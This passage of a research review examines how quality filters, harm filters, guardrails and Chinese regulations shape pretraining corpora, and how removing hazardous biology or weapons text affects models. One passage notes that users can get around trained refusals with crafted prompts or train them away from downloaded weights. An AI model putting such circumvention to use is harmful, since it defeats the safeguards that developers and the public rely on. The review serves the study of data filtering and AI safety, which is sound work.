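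Suppose a corpus scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the left-phrased policies and −0.2, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.6 on the others. On the same policies, in the same order, a model scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, then −0.6, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Within each group of four, the model's strongest positions are on the policies where the corpus's are weakest, yet the correlation (r) is 0.73. Much of the reported correlation could therefore reflect a shared general leaning, even if the model and corpus don't match on particular issues. Correlation also doesn't measure overall strength, so a model with twice the corpus's score on every policy would have an r of 1.

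The correlation also can't identify which corpus influenced a model, because the corpora are so similar. Their scores on the eight policies correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb's scores correlate with Dolma 3's at 0.956. Since Falcon2's scores correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.88, they must also correlate with Dolma 3's at about 0.70 or higher, even though Falcon2 wasn't trained on Dolma 3.

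The Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction, which suggests that a model's political leaning doesn't come only from its later training as an assistant. The results are consistent with pretraining text shaping a model's positions, but the researchers call the link associative, and it can't show how much a model's answers would change if a developer removed some of the text.

### How quality filters change the mix of topics

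Wettig and colleagues applied two quality filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext, to their corpus of 200 billion tokens. For each filter, they kept the 30 billion tokens with the highest scores. DCLM-fasttext scores pages for similarity to a reference set that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

The table shows each topic's share of the text before and after filtering, as reported in the paper's appendix. The figures in brackets, calculated from these shares, show how much of each topic's original text remained.

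| Topic | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% (16% survived) | 12.4% (24%) |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% (33%) | 7.6% (18%) |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (58%) | 8.4% (31%) |
| History | about 2.3% | 9.0% (60%) | 3.2% (21%) |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% (7%) | 5.9% (12%) |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% (3%) | 8.8% (16%) |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% (3%) | 3.8% (8%) |

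The FineWeb-Edu filter removed 85% of the corpus and 84% of the political text, so the share of politics rose slightly. It kept 60% of the history text but only 3% of the sport text. These differences between topics are as large as those some developers might produce with deliberate topic rules.

The filters also changed the kinds of pages in the corpus. DCLM-fasttext raised the share of comment sections and forums from 8.3% to 12.4%, while reducing news articles from 9.0% to 3.9% and organisations' announcements from 3.4% to 0.6%. These figures cover all topics, but they suggest that the politics content, whose share grew, contains more discussion and fewer news reports. A county's polling notice would probably count as an organisation's announcement, a format in which only about 3% of the text survived.

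Much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit comes from these shifts in topics and formats. Models of about a billion parameters averaged 51.6 on nine tests without filtering, 54.2 with FineWeb-Edu, and 53.8 with random pages that matched FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats. Matching the proportions therefore recovered 84% of the average gain. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it recovered 73%. Matching topics alone recovered 29% of the average gain, and matching formats alone recovered 33%.

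The 84% is a share of a small difference, so an error of 0.3 points in one score would change it by more than ten percentage points. For DCLM-fasttext, the proportions recovered only 35% of the gain, so most of that filter's benefit came from choosing among pages of the same topic and format. FineWeb-Edu also does more than change proportions, because the model trained on its selection was worse at predicting ordinary pages from the original corpus than the model trained on its proportions alone.

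Which topics seem high quality depends on the test that developers want their model to do well on. The best mix of topics the researchers found for MMLU contained 9.6% politics, while the best mix they found for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, contained 5.5%.

Older quality filters also affected topics unevenly. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied ten quality and language filters from the period of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models. They collected pages from 10.3 million websites and used each site's "about" page to identify its subject and who ran it. They found that some quality classifiers "act like topical domain filters". Even the rules from DeepMind's Gopher project, which test only features such as length, repetition and common words, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from legal sites. Many pages in the most heavily filtered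 groups listed products and had probably consisted mostly of pictures.

A filter's effect on a topic can also differ between languages. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) describes an educational filter built for Romanian using FineWeb-Edu's scoring scale. Food and dining made up similar shares of the unfiltered Romanian and English text, but filtering raised its share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The topic labels came from a different classifier in each language, so the difference may not be due to language alone.

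### Style and similarity

Quality classifiers also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by about 0.4. At the usual threshold of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages would have passed even though their originals scored 2 or less.

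The classifiers' average scores rose after rewriting in all 26 subject areas examined. Some of the increase may reflect real improvement, since a rewrite can remove clutter. The classifiers also process at most 512 tokens, so a more concise version might fit more of a long page's content within that limit.

The teacher's labels may be part of the problem. Human raters scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did using the same criteria. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed a lot when the text was rewritten, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. A preference for encyclopaedic style would also make a filter more likely to remove climate pages like the farmer's blog about failing wells.

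Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied a different kind of quality classifier, which learns to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web text. DCLM-fasttext is one of these. An ideal classifier of this kind would give a document x the score

s(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

Here p_ref is how likely the document is in the reference set, and p_web is how likely it is in the web text. A document scores well if it is common in the reference set and rare on the web. Suppose two topics each make up 2% of the reference set, but one makes up 8% of the web and the other 0.5%. If the score depended only on topic, pages on the first would score 0.2 and pages on the second 0.8.

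Experiments with small models supported this account. As the researchers made the filter stricter, models usually did better on a benchmark of science questions but often got worse at predicting text from the reference set. The filter was mostly removing pages very different from the least web-like part of that set, rather than simply finding more text like the set as a whole. The researchers conclude that the scores reflect something close to similarity of style or subject, and that such filters are best seen as a way to match the benchmarks.

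### Differences between websites

Quality filters can remove most of a website's pages, because pages from one site tend to get similar scores. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about three million pages from 532,628 hosts (a host is roughly a website) with ten classifiers. Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between pages on the same host accounted for the rest.

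Different classifiers can favour different hosts. DCLM-fasttext gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, while one of Nvidia's classifiers gave non-English hosts a median of 0.37 and English hosts 0.49. All of these classifiers were trained on English data. If a corpus contains few pages from some part of the web, the choice of quality filter may be the reason.

Some of the text that these filters would keep is never crawled. Ostendorff, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, compared how fully Common Crawl had covered 5.7 million hosts with the share of each host's pages that passed a quality filter. The correlation was −0.08, so the crawler wasn't covering high-scoring hosts more fully. In one 2024 crawl, Common Crawl did not collect an estimated 58 million high-scoring pages whose addresses it already knew. Many were on the sites of news publishers and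 scholarly archives, which probably hold much of the web's reporting on elections and research on climate. The estimate assumes that uncollected pages are as good as the collected ones from the same host.

Ostendorff proposes scoring about three pages from each host and then collecting more from the hosts whose pages score well. In simulations, this produced up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per page collected as treating all hosts equally. The paper warns that it could also reduce the range of languages, regions and kinds of content in the crawl. A county website full of short notices might score badly on its first three pages. The crawler would then skip the rest, and comparing the corpus before and after filtering wouldn't reveal the loss.

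### More political text and less partisan text

Both filters that Wettig and colleagues tested raised the share of politics. Yet Dolmino 3, which is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, has less partisan text (4.9% compared with 6.0%). Both results can be right because political pages aren't always partisan. For example, if a filter raised politics from 8% to 12% of a corpus, but the partisan share of political pages fell from 60% to 35%, partisan text would fall from 4.8% to 4.2% of the corpus.

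Some filters may well shift a corpus toward neutral text. FineWeb-Edu raised the share of knowledge articles, which WebOrganizer defines as objective and neutral in style, from 3.6% to 15.2%. DCLM-fasttext raised it only to 6.9% and also increased the share of comment sections, where partisan argument is probably more common.

However, the difference between Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 may have little to do with filtering. Documents from the 94 news outlets make up about 1.3% of Dolma 3 but 0.12% of Dolmino 3, a much larger drop than in partisan text overall. This suggests that the two corpora draw on quite different sources. Of the equivalent corpora for Olmo 2, the more filtered one had more partisan text (7.0% compared with 5.8%). To measure how a quality filter affects partisan text, researchers would need to label the same pages for political leaning before and after applying that filter alone.

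## What harm filters and government content rules take out

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the word list used to filter C4 removed 42% of documents classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The list also removed an unusually high share of pages that mention gay or lesbian people, including legislative debates on same-sex marriage.

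Later audits have tested classifiers as well as word lists. They confirm that harm filters affect some groups of people more than others, but how much more depends a lot on how researchers measure it.

### Four filters and three guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran seven systems on sentences that mention named people, nationalities or gender identities, drawn from 102,727 English documents in a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Four of the systems are filters for pretraining data, including the C4 word list, which came from the image company Shutterstock. The other three are guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

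The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, according to who the sentence mentions.

| System | Looks for | Men, women | Cisgender, transgender | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | Sexual vocabulary | 47.3, 61.4 | 48.5, 76.8 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase word list | Slurs | 6.0, 6.0 | 5.7, 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | Toxic comments | 23.5, 25.5 | 23.0, 20.5 | 8.1 |
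| HateBERT | Abusive language | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 14 kinds of risk | 19.4, 30.1 | 21.5, 38.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 66 kinds of risk | 31.3, 43.3 | 33.0, 48.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Harms in many languages | 42.1, 56.5 | 43.6, 68.3 | 98.7 |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of women more often than those of men, and mentions of transgender people more often than those of cisgender people. The other three filters showed little or no such gap, except that Dolma flagged mentions of people questioning their gender at a high rate. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones because its list lacks the relevant vocabulary. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups.

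A higher rate is also not necessarily a mistake, because the Shutterstock list targets sexual words and pornography on the web often mentions women. To show that a filter is unfair to women, researchers would need to compare how often it flags harmless sentences about women and about men. The study doesn't report these error rates.

The figures for Central Americans are so close to 100% that they may come mostly from one kind of page, perhaps pornographic sites that label performers by nationality. There were only 9,975 sentences across all 17 world regions. The margins of error are calculated as if each sentence were independent, although sentences from the same page or website tend to be alike.

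Another problem is that the rates, according to the paper, cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they can't show how much of all the text about a group a filter would remove. Suppose the four filters together flag 400 of 10,000 sentences about men and 300 of 10,000 about women. If the Shutterstock list flagged 47.3% of those 400 sentences and 61.4% of those 300, it flagged 189 sentences about men and 184 about women, almost the same number.

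The published rates don't quite fit this description either. For men, the four filters' rates add up to only 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences weren't flagged by any of them. The direction of the gaps may well be right, but it would be unwise to read the rates as shares of text lost from a corpus.

### What two annotators would have kept

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, including a sentence from a film review that describes a drag queen. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which one student wanted to keep for people who have warts.

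These percentages don't measure how often the filters are wrong across the web, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Those sentences are probably harder to judge than average, and clear cases, such as pornography that every system flags, would be less common in the sample than in a crawl.

The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of sentences. Kappa was only 0.46 because both usually voted to keep. If they voted to remove at the same rate, these figures imply that each wanted to remove about 17% of the sentences and that they agreed on removing about 9%. The share kept would then be 91% if a split vote keeps the sentence and 76% if it removes it.

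Their reasons show that some of the choices were hard. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both groups include advertisements for sexual services.

Finally, the students judged single sentences, while many filters act on whole pages. The original C4 rule drops any page that contains a listed word, so one crude word can remove thousands of useful ones. A sentence that is harmless by itself may also come from a page that most people would want to remove. Two students' judgments can show that people often disagree with these systems, but reliably estimating how often would require more annotators, from more varied backgrounds, reading complete pages.

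### How many mentions of people disappear

*What Are They Filtering Out?* gives a clearer baseline for measuring what filters remove. It drew five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl and found an average of 128,025 mentions per sample of people who could be matched to Wikidata, a public database. It grouped these people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial, then measured how many mentions each of seven filters would remove.

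| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as model | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
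| Quality filter, OpenWebText as model | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Each harm filter removes a small share of mentions, generally a larger share of those of women than of men. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The quality filter that favours pages resembling OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts, changes women's share much more, raising it to 24.7%.

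Some of the lost text is what the filters are meant to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions disappeared, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common before filtering. For men, the occupations were much the same before and after filtering and included politicians. The study covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it can't measure losses for private individuals.

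The word lists also match harmless text. One of the five most common matches for the Shutterstock list was "dick", which is also a first name, so C4's rule could drop a page about former US vice president Dick Cheney or a county's sample ballot that lists a candidate called Dick. Common matches for Hatebase included "slave", which appears in histories of slavery, and "married to".

Two filters for toxic language can remove different text. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who switched from Dolma's classifier to profanity-check would therefore keep much of the text that the first filter removed, and lose other text instead.

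Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. The one based on OpenWebText removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that harm filters had flagged. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences and kept over 90% of the flagged ones.

### Dialect and the limits of automatic labels

Filters can also remove a group's text because of how its members write. The C4 word list removed 37% of the documents that Deas and colleagues classified as African American Language, reducing them from 447,032 to 280,604, compared with about 8% of the whole corpus. The dialect made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, but 0.007% in the first RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu.

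Filtering also changed which features of the dialect were common. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature in the C4 documents before filtering but was far less common afterwards. Counting documents would not reveal this change, because two corpora can contain equal amounts of a dialect but represent its speakers differently.

The figures of 37% and 42% describe text that a classifier associated with the dialect, and may be too high or too low for text that the dialect's speakers wrote. Deas and colleagues used the same classifier as the 2021 C4 audit, and it was wrong about more than half of the C4 documents that native speakers checked.

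The word list did remove much of the offensive text it targeted, but annotators considered 28.9% of the remaining dialect texts unsuitable for a model to generate. The annotators were all native speakers, but they agreed only slightly on which texts were unsuitable (kappa was 0.19) and not at all on which reinforced stereotypes. A developer therefore can't solve this just by asking one person from the affected group to label the training examples.

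Two of the three newer filters that didn't favour the English associated with white Americans used Wikipedia as an example of good text. This is surprising because Wikipedia contains little of the dialect. A filter's effect on a dialect is hard to predict from a description of its reference texts.

### Discussing a harm and committing it

Many of these mistakes occur because a page about hatred, suicide or violence uses the same words as a page that promotes them. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) propose three labels to tell such pages apart. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with a harm, "topical" pages discuss one, and "toxic" pages are themselves harmful or encourage harm. A news report about threats against election officials would be topical, while a post urging people to threaten them would be toxic.

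The researchers wrote a prompt with these definitions and had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of three sources. They looked for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, sexual harm, illegal activities, self-harm, and "ideological harm", which includes conspiracy theories, health disinformation and political radicalisation.

| Corpus | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, ideological | Topical, ideological |
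|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

In FineWeb, a filter that couldn't tell discussion of a harmful topic from harmful content would remove nearly three pages that only discuss such a topic for each toxic page. For ideological harm, the ratio would be 3.5 to 1. The problem is greater in the two filtered corpora than in the raw crawl, partly because their filters remove shopping pages and so leave a larger share of pages about news, health and law.

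Classifiers have difficulty distinguishing harmful content from reports of harm in political text. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier, HarmFormer, on labels from GPT-4o. Its precision was 92% and its recall 88% for sexual harm, but 64% and 57% for ideological harm, and 59% and 44% for hate and violence. Most of the false positives were pages that only report a harm, such as a page that quotes one person's hateful statement about another. Election coverage often includes such quotes.

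Safe pages made up a far smaller share of the test set than they do of the web, so precision would probably be lower on a full crawl. The teacher, GPT-4o, made similar mistakes on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. It found only 57% of the ideological harm and also had trouble with reports. The percentages in the table are therefore estimates from an imperfect classifier, but the large number of topical pages is still a good reason to treat those pages separately.

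Climate text could raise the same difficulty. An article promoting a false claim about global warming might count as pseudoscience and be labelled toxic, while an article explaining why the claim is wrong would be labelled topical. Both might contain the same sentence about polar bears. A filter that removes both articles would remove the criticism along with the false claim.

### Political text

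Harm filters can remove political content by accident, although none of the four pretraining filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited is designed to detect it. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 documents that C4's word blocklist had excluded, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters contained legal and political documents, or text on science and medicine. An ordinary polling notice would probably pass unless a candidate's name was on the list.

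Some guardrails have political categories. Stranisci and colleagues also ran the three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Of the sentences that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe, 22.8% were labeled "politically sensitive". Each guardrail labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences unsafe, so Qwen3Guard labeled between about 890 and 2,460 sentences politically sensitive, or less than 1% of the set. It may have labeled some of these only "controversial", a label that the researchers generally merged with "unsafe".

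The other two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, flagged different content. Llama Guard 3's most common categories were intellectual property (34.7%), privacy (33.9%) and indiscriminate weapons (6.7%), so any elections category can account for at most 6.7% of its verdicts. Three quarters of MD-Judge's verdicts concerned toxicity and how groups are represented. Whether political text counts as unsafe depends on which list of harms the developer adopts.

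One sentence in the audit accused the Democratic Party of letting in large numbers of foreigners to support a voter drive. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails classified it as unsafe. One student noted that removing it would lose a political point of view. Overall, students cited the expression of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences and slanted political framing as a reason to remove 17.

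Companies build guardrails for deployed chatbots, where a false alarm blocks one answer. The audit shows what their categories would remove if a developer used them to clean a pretraining corpus, but not that any developer has done so. The audit also presented each sentence to the guardrails as though a user had typed it into a chat, without the page around it, so an accusation quoted in a fact-check would look the same as one in a campaign leaflet.

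### China's rules on training data

Article 7 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in 2023, sets rules for pretraining data but doesn't list any topics to remove, political or otherwise. It requires providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the quality, truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their data.

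An earlier draft would have made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data sources, but the final version dropped this provision (Library of Congress, 2023). Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must still apply for a government security assessment.

The measures are more explicit about what models may generate. According to *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), generated content must follow "socialist core values" and must not incite subversion or damage the nation's image. A provider could try to comply by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain questions, or blocking answers after the model has written them.

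A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives much more detailed instructions for training data. It took effect in November 2025 and has two main rules:

- Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not use the source. The provider must run the same check again on what it has collected.
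- The provider must then filter all training data to remove such information, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks.

The standard defines illegal and unhealthy information as content with any of 29 listed types of risk. A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If 6% of a newspaper's articles break the rules, the provider must exclude the entire newspaper, including its weather reports and football results, but if only 4% do, the provider can keep the newspaper and filter out individual articles. Excluding whole sources can therefore remove many pages on topics that no official has objected to.

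Errors in the check can have the same effect. Suppose a provider's keyword list catches every prohibited page but also flags 4% of harmless ones. A source would then reach the 5% limit when only about 1% of its pages were prohibited. Sources that report on sensitive subjects would be most at risk, because their harmless pages are the most likely to contain the keywords.

The standard also requires providers to combine foreign and domestic sources "reasonably", which could affect the mix of viewpoints even if they remove no individual pages. At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of the listed risks, and a model must answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or try to obtain illegal and unhealthy information.

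Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and other model developers helped to draft the standard, so they know about it, but it is less clear how closely they follow it. According to the introduction to the English translation, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, officials may not be able to enforce the stricter provisions in such a competitive industry.

### What companies are reported to remove

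There is some indirect evidence of political filtering in practice. Citing a 2024 *Financial Times* article, Ball and Hackemann report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out problematic information and building a database of sensitive keywords about violations of socialist values, such as inciting the subversion of state power.

A keyword filter can remove more than the government rule behind it prohibits. For example, the rule may target pages that encourage subversion, but a keyword list would also match a court report on a subversion trial or an official speech condemning subversion. The filter would in effect exclude a topic when the government objected only to a position on it.

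Neither the standard nor the reported account of keyword filtering includes the number or subjects of the documents that any company removed. DeepSeek's chatbot and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but this doesn't show that documents about it were filtered out, because a model can be trained to refuse questions about events that its pretraining data covers well. The Chinese regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

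*Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced with a refusal. The refusal probably came from a separate filter on the output. The first answer suggests that some critical text reaches the training data, because a model trained without any criticism of Xi would have been less likely to produce it.

Text can also be missing because it never reached the public web. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the text available in that script. The developers of those models may have removed nothing political, and an audit of their filters would not reveal the cause because the censorship happened before the crawl.

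### The censorship argument and the reply to it

Ball and Hackemann argue that methods for making AI safer can also serve censors. The same code can train a classifier to recognise instructions for making a weapon or criticism of a government, depending on the labels. Better language models make it easier to remove abstract ideas and viewpoints as well as particular words. If a model's training data leaves out an event, the model may be unable to describe it unless someone supplies the information later.

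Every filter suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety work. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. This definition would allow a filter to remove instructions for making a nerve agent but not reports of a government's crimes. Some cases, such as election misinformation, would still be hard to judge because countries draw the line between harmful and legitimate speech differently.

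Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop, because the same methods, such as filters for hazardous science, can prevent serious harm, including models helping criminals and terrorists. They also consider the objection that the danger is exaggerated, since governments can censor AI by other means, such as banning foreign models, and courts in liberal democracies can restrain officials who try to control what models say. However, courts offer weak protection where they are not independent, and in the United States the law may protect a private company's right to slant its own model.

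Another obstacle is the computing needed to filter pretraining data and retrain a model, which Ball and Hackemann rate as very high, compared with negligible to moderate for controls on a finished model. Most of their examples of political interference involve controls of the latter kind. For instance, changes to the political tone of Elon Musk's Grok apparently came from new instructions in its system prompt, the hidden text that guides a chatbot's behavior. Such changes take effect at once and need no new training.

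But the high cost applies mainly to changing an existing model. A company about to train a new model will pay for the training anyway, and a filter adds much less to the cost. Essential AI's student model labelled a web-scale dataset in about a week, and matching keywords would take far less computation. A company that already filters all its data, as the Chinese standard requires, could filter out a political topic by adding words to a list. Cost is therefore a better safeguard against a government that wants to alter an existing foreign model than against one that can give orders to a developer before training begins.

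A censor might still prefer to train a model to refuse, since this is cheaper and easier to update when a new event becomes sensitive. But the knowledge remains in the model, so users can sometimes get around refusals with carefully written prompts, and anyone who can download the weights may be able to train the refusals away. Removing the text before training is slower and less precise, but it could be harder for users to undo.

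## What happens to a model trained without a topic

To find out what a topic contributes to a language model, researchers can train two models that differ only in their data. Both have the same architecture, size and number of training tokens, but an exclusion filter has removed the topic from one model's corpus. If the models perform very differently, the likely cause is the removed text or the text that replaced it.

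Training a large model without a topic takes thousands of hours on expensive hardware, and the published experiments mostly remove hazardous science or medicine. None appears to remove election, political or climate text from pretraining. The existing results are still a useful guide, but they mix several possible effects. A model could lose facts, such as a state's voter registration deadline. It could lose the ability to discuss elections even when a user supplies the facts. It could also keep both the facts and the ability but give answers that lean further towards one side.

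### Removing hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* describes the most detailed experiment, run by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers. The researchers wanted to keep the models from learning certain technical facts in biology, which experts had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

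The filter began with a list of 6,178 terms. To build the list, a language model extracted candidates from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as relevant to the hazard, then reviewed each candidate. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in general biology papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the corpus.

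Documents with two or more terms could go to a second stage, a classifier based on the small language model ModernBERT. The classifier dropped a document if any part scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, a very low threshold that favours recall. Even with both stages running on every document, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

The researchers tried several combinations of the two stages. For the first 500 billion tokens, their two main models used only the word list, which removed every document containing two or more of its terms, regardless of subject. The table gives scores in percent.

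| Filter for the first 500 billion tokens | Filter for the last 50 billion | Hazard questions, all answers visible | Hazard questions, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
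| Both stages | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Each hazard question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Filtering removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the prompt listed all four answers, and at least 84% when the models rated each answer separately. The second format is probably the better test of knowledge, because models can often pick the right answer by comparing the options. On the original exam, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

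Filtering hardly changed general ability. MMLU fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the average of the general tests rose for three of the four filtered models. Most of that rise came from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which one filtered model beat the unfiltered one by seven points. Removing biology is unlikely to improve last-word prediction directly, so a difference of a point or two between single training runs doesn't mean much. In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers write that they now consider filtering too little a more common concern than filtering too much.

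That conclusion depends on what the general tests cover, because a model could lose many harmless pages without a measurable drop on MMLU. On labelled test documents that included web pages, the word list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even after the classifier's review, the filter dropped a report on oil prices that mentioned a Covid variant and the Wikipedia page of a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. It also dropped a translation exercise about drought monitoring and early warnings of extreme weather, so a biology filter removed a little climate text.

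### When the prompt supplies the facts

The researchers also tested whether the filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of relevant papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one.

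The filter had therefore removed facts from the models but left most of their ability to read about the subject. The test was easy, though. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer from the abstract, so a model only had to find the answer in a short passage. The test doesn't cover harder tasks, such as judging whether two papers contradict each other.

If the same holds for elections, a chatbot trained without polling notices could still give the right opening hours if a search tool found the county's page. It would do worse without search, or when a question required background missing from the page.

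### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar Anthropic experiment that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team built six classifiers and tested most of them on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of the harm, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94.

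Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned everything with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the hazard questions than one trained without any filter. Sonnet had classified the test documents best, but adding it made the filter useless, perhaps because real web pages differ from the synthetic test documents. The researchers also suspect that a prompt can't specify this kind of harm as well as labelled examples can.

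They settled on the small classifier alone and trained matched pairs of medium-sized models on equal numbers of documents. Accuracy on hazard questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered model lost a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, code, prose and mathematics did not drop significantly at the chosen threshold. With more aggressive filtering, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

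Anthropic published neither the exact size of the models nor the share of documents removed, so it is hard to tell whether the effect was smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* because the filter removed less text or because the models would have known less about the topic even without filtering. The team also chose its threshold after comparing results at several thresholds, so a repeat of the experiment might show a slightly weaker effect.

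### Removing words instead of pages

Filters that drop whole pages have trouble with pages only partly about the topic, such as a profile of a football club's owner who once ran for mayor. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They cite an earlier observation that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. If a model can learn from fragments like these, a document filter has to discard a lot of harmless text to remove them all.

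They tried to remove medicine, a safe substitute for a hazardous subject, while keeping the models' knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. First they had to label every token, so they ran sample texts through an existing language model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many of these features respond to one recognisable kind of content, and 600 of them related to medicine.

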